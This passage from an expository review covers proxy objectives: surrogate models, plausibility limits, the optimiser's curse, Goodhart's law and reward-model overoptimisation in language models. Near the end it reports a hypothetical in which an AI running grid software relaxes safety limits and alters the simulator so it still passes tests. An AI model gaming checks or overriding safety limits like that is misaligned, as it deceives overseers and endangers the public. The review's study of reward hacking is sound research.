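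The lower score in effect penalizes unfamiliar designs, which can include promising new ones. α therefore controls how far the search can move from old designs, with larger values keeping it closer to them.

The protection also depends on which designs gradient ascent reached during training. Gradient ascent moves outwards from the data in steps, but crossover can jump a long way at once, so a genetic algorithm may reach overrated candidates whose scores the training never lowered.

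#### A distance limit for glider wings

*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* uses a simpler safeguard that keeps the search from moving too far from the training data, without changing the surrogate's scores. The surrogate is a group of five neural networks trained on 73,000 simulated examples, each describing a wing and its flying conditions. For each new candidate, the program calculates the average distance to the 20 nearest training examples, using 12 standardised features. This average must not exceed 1.381, a limit that 95 per cent of a separate set of ordinary examples meet.

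The researchers also calculated how wide the error range around each prediction had to be. Relative to the disagreement among the five networks, the range had to be about twice as wide for the most distant examples as for the nearest. Distance from the data therefore helped identify unreliable predictions, beyond what the networks' disagreement revealed.

The search spread 16,384 wings across the permitted ranges. Of these, 13,418 stayed within the distance limit at all three flying speeds, and 2,998 also met the other conditions, such as producing the right amount of lift. The researchers chose 20 wings from the Pareto front and fixed every setting before running 60 new simulations, one for each wing at each speed.

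All 60 designs met the required conditions. In 58 of them, all 14 quantities used in the optimisation fell within their predicted ranges. The other two had slightly more drag than predicted at the lowest speed. This is a much better test than checking random examples, because it uses the designs that the search selected.

The test shows that the surrogate imitates the simulator well, but not that the wings would fly as predicted. The new results came from the same simulator as the training data, and that simulator ignores the viscosity of air. The test also includes no comparison with wings chosen without the distance limit, since all 20 had to satisfy it.

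The features also overlap. Four of the 12, including wing area, can be calculated from the other eight, so a change in span counts several times in the distance. The researchers' choice of features therefore partly determines which wings seem unfamiliar.

#### What the learnability papers add

A surrogate can be accurate in the usual sense, meaning right about most designs drawn in the same way as the data, and still need these precautions. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reviews proofs of this. For one of them, Balkanski and Singer constructed a family of functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions accurately from samples, and it can easily find the minimum of any one of them if it knows the function. But no method that has only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. From the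 samples, a program can learn the value of almost every point, but not the details that determine where the minimum lies.

The paper proposes that the surrogate needs to be accurate only at the points the optimiser visits. It proves this is enough for certain greedy and local searches and for a form of gradient descent. The proofs do not cover genetic algorithms, which are harder to analyse this way because a population can visit many widely separated points.

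Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that the surrogate should learn to rank designs rather than predict their exact scores. Suppose two designs have true scores of 9 and 10. Predictions of 9.6 and 9.4 are close to the true scores but rank the worse design first, while predictions of 109 and 110 are both 100 too high but rank the designs correctly. Their method trains the surrogate mainly on pairs that contain one design from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest.

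They also derive an upper limit on the ranking error, which in simplified form is

ranking error ≤ error on the training pairs + terms for model complexity and sample size + L · (average distance from the near-best designs to the data + other mismatches)

Here L limits how quickly the training loss can change as the designs change. If the near-best designs lie far from the data, the guarantee becomes useless. Lyu and colleagues conclude that in some situations no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. The formula alone does not prove this, since a high upper limit allows a large error without requiring one, but their experiment supports it. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of designs for a standard test function, and every method's ranking error grew as they included designs further from the data.

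Ranking does not solve the problem of impossible candidates. The two hiring models rank all 50 possible people in the same order, yet their outputs for the 20-year-old differ by 92 points.

### How a search gets past a learned check

A search can exploit errors in a learned plausibility measure, as it can with any other score. The earlier check on pairs of values caught 44 of the 50 impossible combinations, but the six it missed all outscored every possible person. When the search optimises performance and plausibility together, it favours candidates that the measure wrongly approves. The image classifiers described earlier had a similar weakness. After they were retrained on fooling images, the search could often still find others.

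Testing the measure on random candidates therefore makes it look more reliable than it is when used in a search. Ma and Zhao analyse the equivalent problem for surrogates that badly overrate a small fraction of candidates. If the fraction is one in 1,000, a random pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one overrated candidate, and the search tends to pick it because its score is too high.

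They recommend auditing the winners instead. The tester repeatedly draws a new pool and measures only the candidate that the surrogate scores highest. If 59 winners from independent pools all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such winners would fail. On three design tasks where they knew every true score, the results of large enough audits had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well the surrogates performed in a search. For R², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33. An audit applies only to the model and the kind of candidates tested, so the tester has to repeat it after retraining the model.

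To check plausibility, the audit needs a judge that doesn't share the learned measure's errors, often a human expert. Ma and Zhao describe a large materials science project that used machine learning to screen millions of possible crystals for stability. An automated laboratory guided by its rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks, but independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. They discovered this by looking closely at the top results, after better average accuracy had failed to reveal it.

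Researchers often omit such checks. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, all 53 studies measured whether their attacks worked and 44 considered stated constraints, but only 11 considered whether the altered records looked realistic. Those 11 used different definitions of realistic. Two did little more than round values that should be whole numbers and keep values within their ranges, while another measured the distance to the nearest training record. A claim that a search produces "plausible" candidates is therefore not very informative unless it includes the measure used.

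People also have trouble judging tables of numbers. Most people can tell at a glance that a picture of static is not a lion, but a row of network measurements looks much the same whether it is possible or not. Some studies in the review question whether human perception is a useful standard for such data. Gressel and colleagues suggest judging the original object instead of the features. For a phishing website, that means looking at the altered page instead of the numbers a program extracted from it.

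### Plausible or new

A strict plausibility limit also removes some of the candidates that a search is supposed to find. The glider limit would reject about one in 20 ordinary examples, even though nothing is wrong with them, and it is much more likely to reject a design unlike any on record. A distance measure places the 30-year-old who held a job while studying as far from the recorded examples as someone who could not exist.

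In benchmark tests by Lyu and colleagues, their search method found designs better than any in its data. One task was to design the body of a simulated ant-like robot so that it moves fast. On a scale where 1 is the best design in a larger hidden set, the best design in the available data scored 0.565, and their method found one that scored about 0.94. On a task about superconducting materials, the improvement was smaller, from 0.400 to 0.506. A search restricted to designs very close to the best recorded ones might have missed these gains.

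But the benchmark does little to penalize implausible suggestions. It counts only the best of the 128 designs each method proposes, so a method could score well even if the other 127 were useless. That may be acceptable when a simulator can check all 128 quickly, but not when a breeder needs years to test each plant.

How plausible a candidate must be also depends on its purpose. Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, argue that an attacker does not need an ordinary-looking record. If an altered application obeys the rules and the bank's model accepts it, the attack has succeeded, and a test that considers only typical applications would miss it. An employer looking for someone to hire does need a realistic profile, because a high-scoring one is useless if nobody matches it.

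When the right balance is unclear, Picheny and colleagues' two-objective method has an advantage over a fixed limit because it gives the breeder a series of plants from ordinary to strange, with the predicted gain for each. Their analysis also shows which traits fall outside the range that contains about 95 per cent of the measured plants. The breeder can then check each unusual plant for a specific problem, such as shoots too weak to carry the fruit, and choose a more ordinary plant if it fails.

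## Proxy objectives that reward outputs no real population could produce

Hand-written scores, surrogate models and plausibility measures are all proxy objectives, because each replaces a goal that the user cannot calculate directly. Write G for a candidate's value by the real goal, M for its measured score and ξ for the error, so that

M = G + ξ.

A search that maximises M favours candidates with a high ξ as much as those with a high G, because M is the sum of the two. In the small hiring example, the employer wants a good employee. Nobody can hire the 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work, so it is reasonable to set that candidate's G at zero, which makes all 60 points error.

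### How selection picks out errors

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. G has variance 1 and ξ has variance σ², so M has variance 1 + σ². The covariance of G and M is 1, because the error adds nothing to it. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

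E[G | M = m] = m · Cov(G, M) / Var(M) = m / (1 + σ²)

If σ is 1, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If σ is 3, the expected value is 0.3, and the other 2.7 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general version of this formula. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a higher expected value, so a stronger search wastes effort but doesn't make the expected result worse.

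The result changes if the errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose that 1,000 real candidates and 1,000 impossible ones all have a true value of zero. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the real candidates, which resemble its training data, and 10 for the impossible ones, for which it had no data. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the highest score is about 3.2 among the real candidates and about 32 among the impossible ones. The chance that a real candidate scores highest overall is effectively zero.

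Ma and Zhao call this inflation of the winner's score a "selection tax". They prove that if errors average zero and extreme ones are no more common than under a normal distribution, screening N candidates inflates the winner's score by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. For 1,000 candidates and σ = 1, that limit is 5.3.

Because of the logarithm, the number of candidates matters less than whether they are real or impossible. Screening a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises the largest expected error only from 3.2 to 4.9, while moving from real candidates to impossible ones multiplies it by ten in this example.

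### The optimiser's curse

The highest-scoring candidate tends to do worse than its score predicts, even when every candidate is possible. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The gap shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that replaced some of their simulation results but kept this conclusion.

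Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In the normal case above, it divides the score by 1 + σ². If every estimate has the same σ, the adjustment lowers the scores but leaves their order unchanged.

When σ differs between candidates, the adjustment can change the winner. Suppose the user expects true values to have mean 0 and variance 1. The real candidate that scores 3.2 then has an expected value of 1.6 and beats the impossible one that scores 32, which has an expected value of 32/101, or about 0.3.

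However, the user has to know that σ is 10 for the impossible candidate. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler and an independent paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate quantities like σ from the data. But there are no data on impossible people, so the user needs another safeguard, such as the distance limits and conservative models described earlier.

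### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

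David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms in 2018, and Gao and colleagues use the same division. The hiring score can illustrate all four.

| Form | What goes wrong | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes random error, which selection favours | The top-scoring applicant is real but performs worse than predicted |
| Extremal | The search leaves the range where score and goal agreed | The 20-year-old with 40 years of work scores 60 |
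| Causal | The score rewards something that accompanies the goal without causing it | Able people stay at school longer, but the extra years do not make them better workers |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the score | An applicant invents several years of work |

Impossible candidates are examples of the extremal form, but the other three forms remain even when every candidate is possible. For example, a constraint may catch a 30-year-old applicant with 13 years of schooling who falsely claims 40 years of work, but the same applicant could falsely claim 11 years without breaking the rule.

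The extremal form can also affect candidates that are possible, such as very long answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. The model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

### When a stronger search helps, stalls or harms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the true goal G changes as a user selects an ever smaller group of candidates with the highest proxy score M. The result depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

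Comparing a good candidate (G = 1) with a poor one (G = 0) shows why. To score above 5, the good candidate needs an error above 4 and the poor one an error above 5. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to pass each threshold.

| Distribution of the error | M above 2 | M above 5 | M above 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 40,000 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
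| Power law, chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^2.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours the good candidate. With exponential errors, the good candidate's advantage stays the same as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, extreme values are common enough that the one-point difference in G hardly matters at a high threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how the expected goal changes as the score rises, for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal rises and then levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, for example. With power-law errors, it rises at first but then falls back towards 0.5, the value expected from a random choice. When the goal also follows a power law, the score remains an excellent guide if the goal has the thicker tail, but becomes misleading if the error does.

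They also give a rough limit on how selective a user can be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between M and G is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. Most searches are far more selective than that. But the limit can be much too strict. In one of their numerical examples, it was about one candidate in 256, while the harm began at about one in four million.

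These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Impossible candidates violate that assumption because they are worthless and the model is especially likely to misjudge them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its thickest tail among the worst candidates. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

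Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. They distinguish three ways in which a proxy can lose its value:

- **Benign:** the score becomes less informative among the top candidates, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

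By these definitions, the power-law example with an evenly spread goal is weak, because the goal falls to its average, not its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong because G and M became negatively correlated among the top candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong form, in which large errors occur mostly among candidates with a low G. In this example, the thinner the tail of the error, the faster the goal falls and the stronger the evidence that a candidate with a very large error is bad. Tail thickness alone is therefore not a sufficient guide when error and goal are linked.

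### Reward models for language models

Language models provide the best measurements of how a search goes past the point where its proxy is reliable. Developers often train them with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training searches for answers that it scores highly.

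Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far this search can go before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked them with the gold model.

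They tested two search methods. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces answer x with probability Q(x) and the search produces it with probability P(x), the divergence is

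KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues calculated it as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

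Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain from best-of-*n* peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

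The independent normal model cannot explain the fall, because in that model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, which arise as the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the search than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

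Every answer in these experiments was a possible piece of text, so a rule against impossible outputs could not have prevented the decline. Real people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. The experiments leave out this source of error because the gold model defined what counted as a good answer.

Those language models belonged to the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

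The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, which treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)}).

C is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true values and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a stronger search cannot make up for a lack of data. More data helps only slowly. If p is 1, multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the limit set by the data by about 40 per cent.

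The square-root formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain for the smallest proxy. A formula proportional to the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so this test hardly distinguishes the two, although the larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or retrain the language model, so their results apply most directly to choosing among answers the model has already produced.

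### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to stop before the peak. Aouad and colleagues suggest that K should grow with the logarithm of pC. For best-of-*n*, this means a user with ten times as many comparisons can choose from roughly ten times as many answers. The rule doesn't give the number of answers to start from, so the user still needs some measurements of the real goal to find it.

Another way to limit the search is to choose at random from the top tenth of a reference population instead of taking the best candidate. No candidate is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole population. If one record in 10,000 is a disastrous mistake, the chance of choosing one is at most one in 1,000. But the protection depends on the reference population. In the small hiring example, the top tenth contains only impossible people if the reference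 population is all 100 combinations, and none if it is limited to the 50 possible ones.

Developers often penalize moving away from a reference distribution, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. If the reference never produces a certain candidate, giving that candidate any probability makes the divergence infinite, which rules it out. But a learned reference model usually gives even absurd candidates a small probability, and the penalty can then be surprisingly weak.

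Suppose an absurd candidate has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution and a proxy score of 10,000, while ordinary candidates score about zero. If the search produces the absurd candidate 1 per cent of the time, the average proxy score rises by 100, but the KL divergence from the reference distribution is only 0.08. The quality of the other 99 per cent of candidates doesn't change. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that when the proxy score has a heavy tail, there is always a way of choosing candidates that gives an arbitrarily high average score, a small KL divergence and a low true value.

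In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

### Improving the proxy and measuring the winners

Collecting new human judgements during the search and retraining the reward model on them can improve the proxy and move the peak further away. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a search into k rounds would add βd · ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Each doubling of k would then add the same amount, so each extra round would add less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows the decline but brings diminishing gains. It also reports similar declines in methods that learn directly from people's choices without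 a separate reward model.

Measuring the real value of the winners is more reliable, when it's feasible. Ma and Zhao propose using the surrogate only to suggest candidates and basing any conclusion about them only on real measurements. A bad surrogate can then waste measurements but cannot make a false conclusion look proven. They also construct a case in which a program that treats predictions as measurements always certifies the wrong candidate without measuring anything.

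In one test, a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the designs predicted a value of 0.43 for its top design, whose true value was 0.34. In another, measuring only the top designs from an audited surrogate's screening took 1/25 as many measurements per good design as testing random candidates. For a campaign that produced 100 designs, the figure was 1/14 when the measurements used for training and auditing were included.

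Excluding impossible candidates before paying for measurements makes sense, because a failed attempt to make or hire one gives no information about which possible candidate is best.

### Harmful outcomes that are possible

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines proxies that lead a capable AI system to outcomes far worse than random actions would produce. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. In the paper's example, an AI system manages the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that the software still passes, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout.

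Their mathematical argument rests on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment.
- The system knows its environment well enough to find the plan with the highest expected proxy score.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so information about one reveals nothing about another.
- The value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the system can bring it about.
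- Acting at random is fairly safe, while pursuing an unrelated objective competently is usually disastrous.

Under these conditions, a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. D depends on the minimum acceptable value V and on a small number ε, slightly above the average value of pursuing an unrelated objective:

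D = V · log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

The minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. If p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, it is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at an impractical amount because they suppose that describing one safe outcome of the grid software might take terabytes and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these informal estimates.

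The independence assumption is also strong, because someone who objects to one blackout probably objects to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal values. They argue that the requirement would still be large if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances.

They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy combined with a sufficiently limited search does better than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others. This supports limiting the search, but a designer can't learn from it which proxy to use or when to stop. Another remedy they discuss is to keep updating the objective as the system acts and people respond, which removes the first assumption.

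#### Are errors with thin tails harmless?

One reply to such warnings is that proxy errors may have thin tails, in which case a stronger search keeps improving the real goal. The independent normal model supports this, and Majka and El-Mhamdi show that some dependence between goal and error does not change the conclusion. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then for a high threshold m,

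E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that condition, a stronger search can be harmful even if all the variables are normally distributed. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. Because the covariance c is negative, the score tends to overrate bad candidates.

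The same can happen when a search mixes real and impossible candidates. In the example with 1,000 of each, suppose each impossible candidate has a true value of −5 to the user. The errors in each group are still normally distributed, but the winner scores about 27 and has a true value of −5. Thin tails are reassuring only if the errors are also small enough or unrelated enough to the goal.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) objects that nobody can check these conditions for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the full goal. It concludes that continued optimisation will plausibly cause harm by default, that nobody can know in advance at what point the harm will begin, and that developers should therefore limit optimisation on principle.

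The first step is weaker than the rest, since not knowing the tail of an error doesn't show that the tail is thick. Gao and colleagues also managed to predict the later part of a curve from its earlier part, though they could do this because the gold model gave them the true value of every answer. The case for a cautious limit is much stronger where nobody can measure the goal even occasionally.

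### What feasibility constraints leave behind

In the example with equal true values, a perfect filter would remove all 1,000 impossible candidates and reduce the winner's expected error from about 32 to 3.2. The winner would then be a real candidate, but its true value would be no higher than that of the other 999.

A filter also has to catch nearly every impossible candidate to have much effect. If it catches 990 of the 1,000, one of the remaining ten still wins about 99 per cent of the time. Even if it misses only one, that candidate wins about 37 per cent of the time, so the user still has to reduce the errors on unfamiliar candidates or check the winner.

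A filter also cannot correct a score that gives the wrong weight to a feature. Suppose that in the small hiring example a year of schooling is worth one point instead of two, so that the true value is E + W − A. Among the 50 possible people, the four with the highest score each score 10 but have a true value of −10. A 30-year-old with 13 years of schooling and 10 of work has a higher true value, −7, but scores only 6. The employer would choose one of the four, even though all of these people could exist and the score contains no random error.
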